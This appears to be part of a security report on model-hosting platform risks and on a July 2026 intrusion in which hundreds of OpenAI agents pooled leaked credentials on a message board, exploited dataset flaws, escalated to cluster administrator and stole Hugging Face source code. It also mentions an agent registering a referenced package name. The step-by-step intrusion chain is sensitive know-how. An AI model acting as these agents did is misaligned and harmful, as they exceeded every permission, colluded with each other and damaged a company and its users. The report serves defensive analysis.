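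If each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a working token, the formula for repeated attempts in the previous section gives a 70% chance that at least one of them finds one. Without sharing, only about one agent on average would have a token, but if the agents share their finds, all 1,200 can use any token that one of them finds. The calculation assumes that the agents search independently and all read the board, so it gives an upper limit on what pooling could add.

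Credentials in a shared store also remain available after the agents that found them have finished. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service. They used the keys to make themselves administrators of the service, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Anyone cleaning up after such an incident has to stop the agents, find the store and revoke every credential in it.

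Agents can also keep shared material on public services. Storing tools, stolen data or instructions on an outside service for later use is called staging. Trusted services are useful for this because defenders can't easily block them. A company whose researchers download models from Hugging Face has to allow that traffic. Its firewall can usually detect only an encrypted connection to a familiar address, so it can't distinguish a researcher uploading a dataset from an agent uploading stolen files. The files also stay available after the agent's sandbox shuts down.

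An agent with a leaked account can skip registration, which took Mythos 5 hundreds of actions on PyPI. An existing account may also have months of innocent activity, so the service has less reason to distrust it than a new one. In July, OpenAI's agents also used paste sites, screenshot services and other web tools without breaking into any account on them.

An intruder who stages files on somebody else's service may be unable to remove the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, which helped the companies establish that they were dealing with the same incident. Some of the agents' files in that account had been publicly accessible, so the agents may have leaked the credentials again to anyone who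 found them.

### Secret scanning

Secret-scanning software searches text for strings that look like credentials. This is easy when the issuer gives its tokens a distinctive format. Demir and colleagues confirmed that 85% of the strings that looked like Telegram tokens worked. Only 119 of 1.9 million GitHub candidates worked, because the scanner's pattern also matched many harmless identifiers. Scanners therefore often check with the issuing service that a candidate is valid before alerting anyone.

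Scanning is most useful before publication. GitHub's push protection, for instance, can stop a developer from publishing a commit that contains a recognisable secret, but it tends to be slow to detect keys for new services. GitGuardian found 113,000 new keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in public commits during 2025, and cites them as an example of this delay.

Hugging Face (2024) announced that it would scan repositories with TruffleHog, an open-source scanner that Demir and colleagues also used. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the scan runs every time somebody uploads a change, and the uploader gets an email if the scan finds a secret and confirms that it works. The uploader gets no email if that check fails, for example because of a network error, and can also switch the emails off.

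OpenAI's agent nevertheless found 14 working tokens in a public dataset on the platform. OpenAI does not explain how the tokens got there or why they still worked. One possible explanation is that people who upload datasets of collected text usually don't own the tokens in them. An email to the uploader may therefore reach someone who doesn't care, and the owners are not told. A scan that runs only on new uploads would also miss files that were on the platform before scanning began.

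Scanners that search only code miss credentials leaked elsewhere. In GitGuardian's data, 28% of the leaks inside companies in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in chat and project-management tools such as Slack and Jira. A company that fixes only the secrets a scanner has confirmed also misses those that can't be tested automatically. GitGuardian says these make up 46% of critical secrets, though it sells a product that ranks them by other means.

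### Revocation by the issuer

Scanning shortens how long a leaked token works only if somebody then revokes it. The issuer can do this fastest, because it controls the system that accepts the token. GitHub passes leaked tokens on to their issuers, and its *Databricks and HubSpot join our token scanning program* (2020) listed 24 partners that could notify the developer or revoke the token. GitLab, another site for sharing code, immediately revokes its own personal access tokens when it finds them. For Amazon and Google cloud keys, GitLab only notifies the issuer, which decides what to do, according to its *Automatic response to leaked secrets*.

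Issuers have reason to hesitate before revoking a leaked key, because a company may have copied it into several programs that would all stop working. GitGuardian believes that many owners leave leaked keys active for this reason. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each application, so that an owner can revoke one without affecting the others.

Hugging Face also lets anyone who finds a leaked token revoke it, even if they have no rights over the account. The token stops working immediately and the owner gets an email. This could help with leaks in datasets, where the first person to notice a token is often a stranger. A malicious finder could revoke a token to interrupt the owner's work, but someone with the token could usually do more harm by using it. The service gives the same response whether or not the token exists, so an intruder can't use it to check whether stolen tokens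 are valid.

Revoking a token, even quickly, does not undo what an intruder has already done with it, such as copying private files or publishing an app under the owner's account. In May, OpenAI's agents had a relay running 45 minutes after their first recorded write to Hugging Face, so a one-hour response would have been too late to prevent it. If an employer revokes a token's access to the employer's organisation on Hugging Face, the token still works for everything else its owner can reach.

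Removing a leaked credential from public view does not revoke it. GitGuardian found credentials in Docker registries (stores of packaged software) that their owners had exposed by accident. Some credentials still worked after the owners closed off access to the registries, so anyone who had copied them earlier could keep using them.

### Alerts on unusual use

Alerts on unusual use can catch a stolen token that no scanner has found. The service compares each request with the token's past use and warns the owner if, for example, a token that has only downloaded one model starts creating repositories. Giving each application its own token makes unusual use easier to spot, because each token then has a narrow, predictable pattern. According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, administrators of paying organisations can monitor how members' tokens are used.

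Such alerts work poorly for a token with little history or with varied legitimate use. They can also miss an agent that makes a few ordinary requests, like the one that used a single token to look for a file on 13 May. Making the alerts more sensitive produces more false alarms, and owners may stop reading them.

Owners also have little time to revoke a leaked token. The first malicious file was uploaded to Hugging Face about 19 hours after the 14 tokens were discovered on a Friday morning. OpenAI does not state whether one of those tokens authorised the upload. If one did, its owner would have had to notice the alert and revoke the token before 04:30 UTC on Saturday to prevent it.

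## Models, datasets and hosted apps that run code

A write token lets its holder upload files to a hosting platform, and some of those files run as programs on the machines that open them. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learns in training, but software has to turn the file back into a working model, and some file formats let the file's author control how. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes data-based formats, which hold values in a fixed layout, from code-based formats, which hold instructions for rebuilding the model. Datasets can also carry code, and in July OpenAI's agents used a malicious one to get into Hugging Face's workers.

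### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the main software for building models, has long relied on it. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order. Most of them create simple objects such as numbers and lists. Others import a function from the software on the machine, call it with inputs from the file, or alter an existing object. Many harmless models need these instructions, for example to rebuild a component that their author designed. An attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands while the file loads, before anybody has used the model.

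The code in a malicious pickle runs on whichever machine loads the file, usually the downloader's, with the permissions of the account that loads it. Hugging Face can store and serve the file without loading it, so the file can do a lot of harm elsewhere without affecting the platform. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control, and reports that almost all of them were pickles.

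In March 2025, according to Kellas and colleagues, about 45% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model. Qin and colleagues found pickles in 9.3% of the 10,023 popular repositories that users created between July 2025 and June 2026. The lower figure suggests that publishers of new models mostly choose other formats. It doesn't show that the share among all popular repositories fell that far, because the second study left out older repositories, many of which people still download.

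### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

The usual alternative is safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022. A safetensors file stores the weights and a description of their layout. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so loading a file just copies numbers into memory. A bug in the program that reads the file could still create a security risk, although independent auditors have examined the format.

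Safetensors protects only the file that uses it. Publishers often keep a pickle copy of the model in the same repository for older software, and a program that loads that copy gets no protection. Kellas and colleagues also found people who had adapted a model released in safetensors and published their version with an extra pickle file of training settings. The repository may also contain Python code and configuration files, which can lead to code execution without any pickle.

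The weights can be malicious too. An attacker can train a model to behave badly when its input contains a particular phrase, then save it as a valid safetensors file. Loading the file is safe, but if the model controls an agent, the harness will turn its output into actions.

Users who need pickles can load them with restrictions. By default, recent versions of PyTorch let a pickle call only the functions on a short allowlist. Kellas and colleagues tested this loader on 84 malicious and 252 benign models. It blocked all the malicious models but also 95 of the benign ones. Their own loader, PickleBall, uses each machine-learning library's source code to create a separate allowlist for that library. It also blocked all 84 malicious models, along with 51 benign ones. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports an attack that gets past PyTorch's restricted loader, so blocking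 all 84 known samples does not guarantee that a loader will block new attacks.

When a protection blocks harmless models, people turn it off, which weakens security. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files, 15% contained a model that PyTorch would not load with its default settings. The language-processing library flair turns off the restriction in its own code to make its models work, so its users may never learn that PyTorch has a safer setting.

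### Loading code shipped with a model

A model with a new design may need Python code that standard libraries don't yet include. Its author puts the code in the repository, and the downloader's software fetches and runs it when loading the model. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, this normally happens only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. The code then has the same access to files and credentials as any other program the user runs. As with pickles, the downloader bears the risk, but here the attacker can write ordinary Python.

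*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. These include some important models, such as DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 prompted many people to publish variants.

The researchers also scanned the code for weaknesses and malware. One tool flagged 7.7% of these repositories, but more than three-quarters of its findings concerned a routine checking statement that is rarely dangerous. A second tool, which looks for signatures of known malware, flagged 7%, mostly because it detected a harmless 3D file format. Neither result is clear evidence of an attack. Several scanners that Hugging Face uses for model files found nothing in the loading code, but they mainly inspect saved models and don't analyse the Python beside them. A clean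 scan of a weights file therefore gives no assurance about the rest of the repository.

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 developer discussions. Many users thought the setting only let the library read a model's description, so they had no reason to hesitate before turning it on.

### Templates and configuration files

A configuration file lists a model's settings, such as its number of layers. It can be a security risk even though it is plain text, because the library acts on those settings. If a setting can name code to fetch, whoever wrote the file chooses what code runs.

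Chat templates, which are small programs that arrange a conversation in the format a particular model expects, carry a related risk. Libraries normally limit what these templates can do. If an application runs them without those limits, a malicious template can run code on the machine of anyone who downloads the model, or on the servers of a company that hosts it for others. Even a restricted template determines the text the model reads, so its author could insert an instruction into every conversation. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions where a model will read them so that it follows them.

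A flaw in the Transformers library let attackers run code through a downloaded configuration file, even if the user had left remote code switched off. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains that the library could download optimised components from Hugging Face and run them. A setting meant only for internal use selected the component, but the library also accepted that setting from a downloaded configuration file, so an attacker could use the file to name their own repository.

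According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with an optional package called kernels. But NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's range is probably more accurate, because the company traced when the vulnerable code entered the library. Updating to version 5.3.0 or later fixes the flaw in either case.

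Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the 27 weeks before the fix. The kernels package, whose downloads are a better guide to the number of exposed installations, had only about 1.7 million in that time. Neither figure measures attacks, and even the smaller one is a rough estimate of exposure because automated systems may download the same package every time they run.

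Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026. The flaw's public entry in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, is dated 24 May, 81 days later, and gives it a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-4372*, 2026). Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Pluto Security partly blames the release notes, which gave the fix little prominence.

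Other flaws had a similar cause. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) records that, for one type of image-matching model, the library checked the downloaded configuration, instead of the user's setting, for permission to run remote code. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers HuBERT convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a conversion tool that ran text from a malicious model file as code. Three such reports in six months suggest that a user who leaves trust_remote_code off still has to keep the library up to date.

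### Spaces as a source of malware

A Space runs its uploaded program on Hugging Face's machines, so the company bears the risk that hostile code will escape from its container. In a visitor's browser, the app can do only what any other web page could do. Visitors who type a password into the app or upload a private file can still have it stolen, because the app's owner controls what happens to it.

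Attackers can also use a Space to deliver malware to machines whose owners have never visited it. In April 2026, attackers exploited a critical flaw in marimo, a program for Python notebooks, that let strangers run code without logging in. In one campaign, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-39987 update*, they installed malware disguised as kagent, a genuine Kubernetes tool, from a Space with a look-alike name. Many firewalls allow downloads from the company that hosts the Space, which made it a useful download source. Removing the Space would have cut off one source of malware but left the marimo flaw open.

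SC Media's *Multiple attacks weaponizing critical Marimo RCE identified* attributes the findings to Sysdig, a cloud security company, and reports that attacks began within hours of the flaw's disclosure. OffSeq reports 662 exploit events from 11 network addresses between 11 and 14 April. These events include activity by several groups, such as stealing cloud keys and moving on to databases, so the total doesn't show how many machines downloaded malware from the Space.

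### How file scanners decide

Hugging Face scans uploads for leaked secrets and uses several tools to check them for malicious code. A pickle scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions they import. It then checks these against a denylist of dangerous functions, an allowlist of safe ones, or both. A denylist misses dangerous functions that nobody has thought to add, while an allowlist flags harmless ones that nobody has approved yet.

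Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 benign and 92 malicious models.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner could read. ModelScan missed seven of the malicious models it read. Its miss rate of 8.4% implies that it read 83 of the 92, so with the nine it could not read, it failed to catch 16, or 17%. PickleScan's perfect score also leaves out at least seven malicious files that it could not read. A company that uses these tools should treat any file they cannot read as suspect. About 7% of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in popular new repositories had no valid scan result on Hugging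 Face.

The false alarms happen because harmless and malicious models can call the same function. For example, many image-recognition models use a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, and attackers use it too. DITTO traces how the file uses each suspicious function, without running the file, and gives a summary to a language model, which judges whether the use is legitimate. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for PickleScan.

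DITTO's own developers reported its results, assembled the test set and designed two of the attacks in it. The results also depend heavily on which language model it uses. With a small model from OpenAI, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, although these were demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker might also hide text in a file to influence the language model's judgement. The developers tested this once, and DITTO still detected the attack.

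When malicious files are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. If 10 of 100,000 uploaded pickles were malicious, DITTO would flag about 700 harmless files and PickleScan about 28,700, at the rates in the table. PickleScan might do better in practice, because the test set includes harmless files that Hugging Face's scan had already flagged or failed to process. But Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe in the popular repositories and found nothing malicious. Users who often see warnings on harmless models will learn to ignore them.

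Scanners can also miss a file that fetches its payload later. During the scan, the payload is on another server or in another file, and the uploaded file contains only a call that loads more data. Legitimate models contain such calls too. In the tests by Kellas and colleagues, three of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed worked this way. An attacker can also keep the remote content harmless until the scan is over. A scanner could flag every call that loads more data, but this would cause more false alarms. Another option is to run the model in an isolated environment and watch what it does, but a payload may stay inactive if it recognises a test environment.

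### The fake OpenAI repository

Attackers used a delayed payload in a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. OpenAI released the genuine model in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). The security company HiddenLayer found the copy on 7 May and describes it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attackers copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and added an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

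The script first produced fake training output. It then fetched a command from a public paste service, so the attackers could change what it did without editing the repository. On Windows, it eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for remote servers. On other systems the attack failed without an error message. Victims had to run the script to be infected, and loading the model files in the usual way did not run it. A coding agent that follows a repository's setup instructions could run it as easily as a person could.

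The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending projects, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Pluto Security cites the download count as evidence of how many people such a lure can attract. HiddenLayer considers the count "almost certainly artificially inflated". The likes support this view, since 657 of the 667 came from accounts with names in one of two machine-generated patterns.

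A download count records requests for files, and one program can make thousands of them. Only people who downloaded the repository and ran the script on Windows were at risk, and nobody has published how many did. The 244,000 figure is therefore better evidence of the attackers' effort than of how many computers they infected. It may still have led to infections, because a high count pushes a repository up the trending list, where real users find it and take its popularity as a sign of quality.

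Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Their owner had uploaded them on 24 April, about two weeks before the discovery.

### Look-alike names, abandoned names and stolen accounts

The fake repository relied on a plausible name. Hugging Face gives organisations a verified badge, which confirms their identity but doesn't mean that anyone has checked their files. Users who knew to look for OpenAI's badge could have spotted the copy, but a program downloads whatever the name in its code refers to.

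Abandoned account names on model-hosting platforms are useful to attackers. If a research group deletes its account and the platform lets somebody else register the name, old tutorials and programs will still refer to the group's models by the same address. When the new owner uploads a model under the same name as one of the old ones, those programs will download it instead. Claude Mythos 5 exploited a similar gap on PyPI when it registered a package name that a company's setup instructions already mentioned. Platforms can prevent these takeovers by never reissuing a name that other people's software may still use.

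An agent with a stolen write token can change a genuine repository, which keeps its reputation, badge and download history, so the agent doesn't need a deceptive name. Siddiq and colleagues include this kind of account hijacking among the main threats they identify. The agent could replace the weights with those of a model that behaves differently, add a pickle file, or edit the loading code or template. It could also rewrite the instructions that people follow or change a running Space. A write token works on everything its owner can change, so a single leak can affect many models.

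Programs that always request the newest version would receive the change the next time they download the model. The most popular pickle model that Qin and colleagues found had 7.2 million downloads a month, or about 10,000 an hour. If somebody altered a model that popular and the owner restored it an hour later, thousands of altered copies could already be in use. The number might be lower, because many downloads are repeats. The owner can easily restore the old files from the repository's history, but this does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

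### Open uploads or stricter review

Hugging Face lets anyone publish a model without prior review. Students and small companies can share their work as quickly as large laboratories, and others can correct or adapt it within hours. Requiring review would delay this, and reviewers would have to judge unfamiliar designs and might favour organisations they know. The platform has over two million models and gains thousands more every day, so reviewers could not check them all.

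By contrast, the maintainers of OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision software, review every contribution, so a stranger can't publish malware there simply by opening an account. But Siddiq and colleagues counted only 16 repositories on OpenMMLab, so it's hard to judge from this example whether the method would work for two million.

Hugging Face could keep uploads open and review only those where a mistake could harm many people. In the busiest month of the study, its users created 4,898 repositories with custom loading code. Reviewing each for half an hour would take about 2,450 hours, or 15 full-time reviewers. Half an hour is optimistic for unfamiliar code, and reviewers would have to look again whenever an author changed it, but the cost still seems manageable for a large company. Reviewing repositories only before they enter the trending list would take fewer people, and it might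 have stopped the fake Privacy Filter from reaching first place.

### Pinning, signing and safer defaults

Downloaders can protect themselves from later changes to a repository, including any made by a thief, by requesting one exact version, which is called pinning. The safest pin is the version's commit identifier, a long code that changes whenever the files do. A label such as "main" doesn't work as a pin because it always refers to the newest version.

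But pinning preserves everything in the chosen version, including any malware or unfixed flaws, so someone has to examine that version and update the pin from time to time. A pin also covers only one repository, so loading code from a second repository needs its own pin. Some developers in the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read confused pinning with trust_remote_code and thought setting one took care of the other.

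Signing uses a private and a public key, as a passkey does, to let a downloader check who published a file. An agent that has stolen only a write token can replace the file but can't produce a valid signature for the new version. This protection disappears if the private key is stored next to the token, or if the publisher's system automatically signs whatever appears in the repository. The downloader must also know the right public key in advance, since an impostor can sign a fake model with their own key. A valid signature doesn't make a file safe, because an honest publisher may sign a model that contains somebody else's malicious code.

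Siddiq and colleagues also describe an attacker who alters a model already saved on a company's own machines. Checking the model's signature each time it loads would detect the change, but checking it only at download would not.

Software should accept only safetensors or another data-only format unless the user chooses otherwise, and it should stop with an error if no such file exists. If it silently loads the pickle copy instead, an attacker can bypass the protection by deleting the safetensors file. Remote code should be off by default, and no downloaded file should be able to turn it on. When a model needs its own code, the user can read it, pin its version, and run it on a machine that holds no valuable credentials.

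## The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

On Saturday 11 July 2026, an automated worker at Hugging Face opened a dataset that an OpenAI agent had uploaded three minutes earlier. The worker then generated a preview that contained its own credentials. Less than two days later, agents were downloading the company's private source code. They had exploited software flaws to get into the workers, then moved through Hugging Face's systems mostly by using credentials those systems accepted as valid and permissions the company had granted too widely.

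Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, is the primary timeline. Schneier quotes its summary at length, and two commentaries, trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, go through the details. OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August. Each company had evidence that the other lacked. Hugging Face worked from its own logs and logs the agents had left on an outside machine, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts.

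### Scale and pace

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The first action dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last from 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut the agents' network access. noze counts 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. At least 28% of the actions, those of the first two days, took place before the agents got anything out of a Hugging Face worker. During those two days they took over a customer's application on Modal, which became their outside base, and looked for a way into Hugging Face. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents spent only about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face.

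The average pace was just under three recovered actions a minute, rising to more than five on 11 July. One person could not keep that up for days, but it is slow for a large group of agents. METR and Redwood Research counted about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board as taking part, which gives an average of only 25 recovered actions each. The true number was probably much higher, since Hugging Face could count only actions that left a trace in the logs it had.

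In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) adds that the agents on the board exchanged about 70,000 messages and that the 700 joined the attack gradually. According to METR, one agent found Hugging Face credentials, then designed the malicious dataset. It reports that hundreds of others were using the same method within hours. A leaked user token therefore probably authorised the first upload, although OpenAI does not confirm this.

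The agents ran on two OpenAI models. An unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, had a smaller part.

### From one worker to the source code

The table shows the chain of credentials. The agents worked in parallel, so some of the links overlapped in time.

| What the agents held | What it opened | What they found next |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked user tokens with write access | Uploads to the platform | A worker that opened their dataset |
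| A crafted dataset | Files on the worker | The worker's secrets and source code |
| A second kind of crafted dataset | Commands on 41 workers | Service-account tokens and the machines' own temporary credentials |
| Those tokens and credentials | Full control of at least one machine, and the cluster's stored secrets | An access-management secret, a VPN key, a signing key and a key to the code repositories |
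| The access-management secret | Administrator rights on more than one cluster | A list of about 54 cluster destinations |
| The VPN key | The company's internal network | A route to the code repositories |
| The repository key, used over the VPN | Four private repositories | Source code |

The first flaw was a local file disclosure. Hugging Face checked which web addresses a dataset could load data from, but not whether it referred to files on the worker. The crafted dataset referred to such files, and the worker returned their contents. This gave the agent the worker's environment variables, including credentials for the production environment, without running any code on the worker.

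These credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. One agent used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. Another agent also used a credential from the board to obtain a pair of cloud-storage keys, and confirmed that the keys worked. A single disclosure had given several agents access to private data before any of them could run a command at Hugging Face.

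That took another eleven and a half hours. The second flaw was a template injection, in which software runs outside text as if it were part of a program. Here the text was in a dataset's configuration. According to OpenAI, an agent ran its first command on a worker at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. Agents then installed a small control program, which fetched instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results there. Their code eventually ran on 41 workers.

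Each worker ran on a node, one of the machines that make up a cluster. A cloud provider gives each node temporary credentials to identify itself. The control program collected these too, and an agent that presented them to the cluster appeared to be the node. The agent could then request service-account tokens belonging to other programs, because Kubernetes lets nodes request tokens to supply to the programs they run.

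trackr.live explains why this was enough to take over the machine. Among the programs was a storage driver, which connects disks to pods, and its service account had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agent received tokens for it that lasted 24 hours. It created a pod with access to the node's entire disk and used it to gain full control of the node. It then spread across eleven nodes, in such a way that deleting its pods would not have stopped it.

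Kubernetes stores credentials for programs in objects called secrets. One of the secrets the agents read held 136 keys. Hugging Face's cloud provider encrypts secrets on disk by default, but trackr.live notes that this protects them only from someone who steals the disk. The cluster decrypts a secret for any caller with permission to read it, and the agents had that permission by then.

The secrets included the private key that Hugging Face used to sign some of its identity tokens. The agents could now forge tokens instead of stealing them, and Hugging Face had no record of the forged tokens' creation because it had not issued them. On 12 July an internal storage service accepted a forged token. An agent used one to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a set of security challenges.

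The agents also found a key to the company's VPN (virtual private network), which lets approved machines reach internal systems over the internet. The key carried a label meant for automated build systems, so any machine that joined with it received the same access as those systems. The agents first enrolled a compromised node and then, on the evening of 12 July, their outside base on Modal. noze reports that they could reach 181 devices, which allowed them to try to get into those devices but does not mean they succeeded.

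The agents had a key to the code repositories from 19:32 on 11 July, but Hugging Face also restricted access to the repositories by network. The agents downloaded four of them at 00:50 on 13 July, less than two hours after their outside base joined the VPN. The network restriction may have delayed the theft by more than a day, but it did not prevent it, because Hugging Face had stored both the repository key and the VPN key among secrets that the agents could read.

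### Two credentials with very different reach

One GPT-5.6 agent took a node's temporary credential and used it to read information from the cluster about that node and the worker's pod. The cluster denied the agent's requests for wider listings and for the stored secrets because the credential's scope covered only one machine.

The access-management secret belonged to a tool for reaching many clusters from one place. According to OpenAI, an agent used a service-account token from a compromised worker to read the secret, then used the secret to list about 54 destinations. These were the clusters that the tool advertised, and nobody has reported that the agents controlled all of them. trackr.live quotes Hugging Face as finding that the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second.

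This secret was so powerful because several clusters shared it and a provisioning error had put its account in the group that Kubernetes reserves for unrestricted administrators. If each cluster had used its own secret, the same error would have exposed one cluster at a time. Even with a shared secret, an intruder might have seen many clusters without being able to control them if the account had been given only the rights it needed.

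Stealing the secret took no more skill than stealing the node's credential, and the cluster authenticated both correctly. The difference in harm came from the scope of each credential, which Hugging Face had set long before the intrusion.

However, a credential can give more access than its list of permitted actions suggests. The GPT-5.6 agent could not read the cluster's secrets with the node's identity, but other agents used the same kind of identity to request tokens for the storage driver, which could create pods throughout the cluster. Someone who looked only at the refused requests would therefore have underestimated the access that the node credential gave.

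A leaked credential's lifetime also matters. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a security company that found some of the agents' files in public repositories, compares two credentials from those files. One was a cloud session credential that lasted just over six hours. An agent posted it two or three hours after it was issued, so a stranger could have used it for another three or four hours. The other was a database credential with no expiry date. The session credential's short lifetime limited what later visitors to the repository could do, but it hardly hindered the agents.

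### How lateral movement grows

Lateral movement is possible because programs inside a company have to use each other's services. A worker process needs a database, the database needs storage, and each connection needs a credential. An intruder can take that credential from the machine that holds it.

A simple calculation shows how sensitive the result is to what each credential opens. Suppose that every credential leads, on average, to m others that are usable and that the intruder does not already have. The first credential leads to m more, these lead to m², and so on. If m is less than 1, the expected total, including the first, is

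1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

The intruder ends up with an average of two credentials when m is 0.5, five when it is 0.8 and ten when it is 0.9. Reducing m from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore halves the number. If m is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit in this model. In a real company, the growth stops only when the intruder runs out of new credentials or somebody intervenes.

The average hides large differences between credentials. Most stolen credentials may give no further access, as when the cluster refused the GPT-5.6 agent's requests, while a single secret can contain 136 keys. Splitting up a few such collections could lower the average more than restricting hundreds of ordinary accounts. The model also relies on new credentials always being available at the same rate, but several of the 136 keys may have opened the same service.

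Agents probably raise m even if the company's permissions stay the same. A person who copies a long configuration file may overlook a token in it or decide it isn't worth trying. An agent can read the whole file and test everything it finds, and at Hugging Face, hundreds of agents could also try what the others found. Willison (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

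OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code in one worker to administrator and machine-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face dates the use of the access-management secret to 22:43 on 11 July, about six and a half hours after the first command in OpenAI's timeline. SC Media estimates that a human team would normally have needed weeks or months, but its article gives no measured comparison. Part of its explanation is that human intruders often lie dormant between stages, which is partly a choice and not only a limit on their speed.

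### What the agents took

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges and solutions. noze says the datasets contain the solutions, but Dubach notes that Hugging Face does not claim every file was a verified answer. The agents also read operational records of searches people had made on the dataset server, which the company says were the only customer records affected.

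The count of five datasets covers customer content and is a poor measure of how far the agents got inside the company. They took four private code repositories, including the full history of at least one. They also collected credentials for databases, several cloud environments and the company's messaging platform, and dozens of keys for other companies' services. They had access to an internal database too. According to noze, they read it but did not change it, and network traffic records rule out bulk copying. Such records show how much data left a machine, so they are good evidence against a large theft but much weaker evidence against a small one.

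Some of the stolen material then became available to other people. The agents used public Hugging Face datasets to store data and pass it to each other. One agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive before uploading it in five parts, but not all the data was encrypted. SC Media reports that two public repositories contained live credentials and 55 configuration files from a Hugging Face cluster. Hugging Face had also sent the repositories' files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where paying researchers could still get copies.

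Hugging Face said on 16 July, while it was still assessing what had happened to customer data, that there was no sign the agents had altered other people's public models, datasets or Spaces. It repeated this in the July timeline. The company also ran a strong check on its own published software, comparing packages and container images with their expected digests. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anybody edits the file. If the record of expected digests is intact, a match means that the published file is the right one.

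The same is harder to establish for user-uploaded models, because a change made with one of the 14 leaked tokens would look like the owner's work. Hugging Face could compare the affected accounts' activity with what it knew about the agents, but the owners are better placed to recognise a change they did not make. The company asked all users to review recent activity on their accounts and replace their tokens.

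The agents came close to changing Hugging Face's own software. On 13 July they modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the main code. This triggered the company's build system, which ran some of the agents' code, and that code contacted an outside address. According to OpenAI, the proposal was closed and the branch deleted before anything reached production. trackr.live credits a policy that stopped malicious edits to the build scripts with limiting the damage.

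### Independent evidence

Much of this account comes from Hugging Face, which has reason to show that its users' work is safe, and OpenAI, which has reason to show that it understands what its models did. In late July, noze pointed out that no outside forensic analysis had confirmed the timeline. Since then, several outside groups have been able to check parts of it.

METR and Redwood Research had the best access, with about 1,300 agent transcripts, so their counts of agents are more reliable than any that an outsider could infer from Hugging Face's logs. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, and they were studying how the agents behaved, so their work is not an independent inventory of what Hugging Face lost.

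The files SC Media described came directly from the agents. The security company catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, with upload times between 17:01 UTC on 11 July and 01:38 the next morning. They confirm that the agents took control of a machine by three independent routes, listed the cluster's secrets and found the access-management tool. They also include programs for searching disk backups and record an attempt to get into another database, which the agents did not obviously need to find challenge solutions. The files cover about eight and a half hours of the 108-hour campaign.

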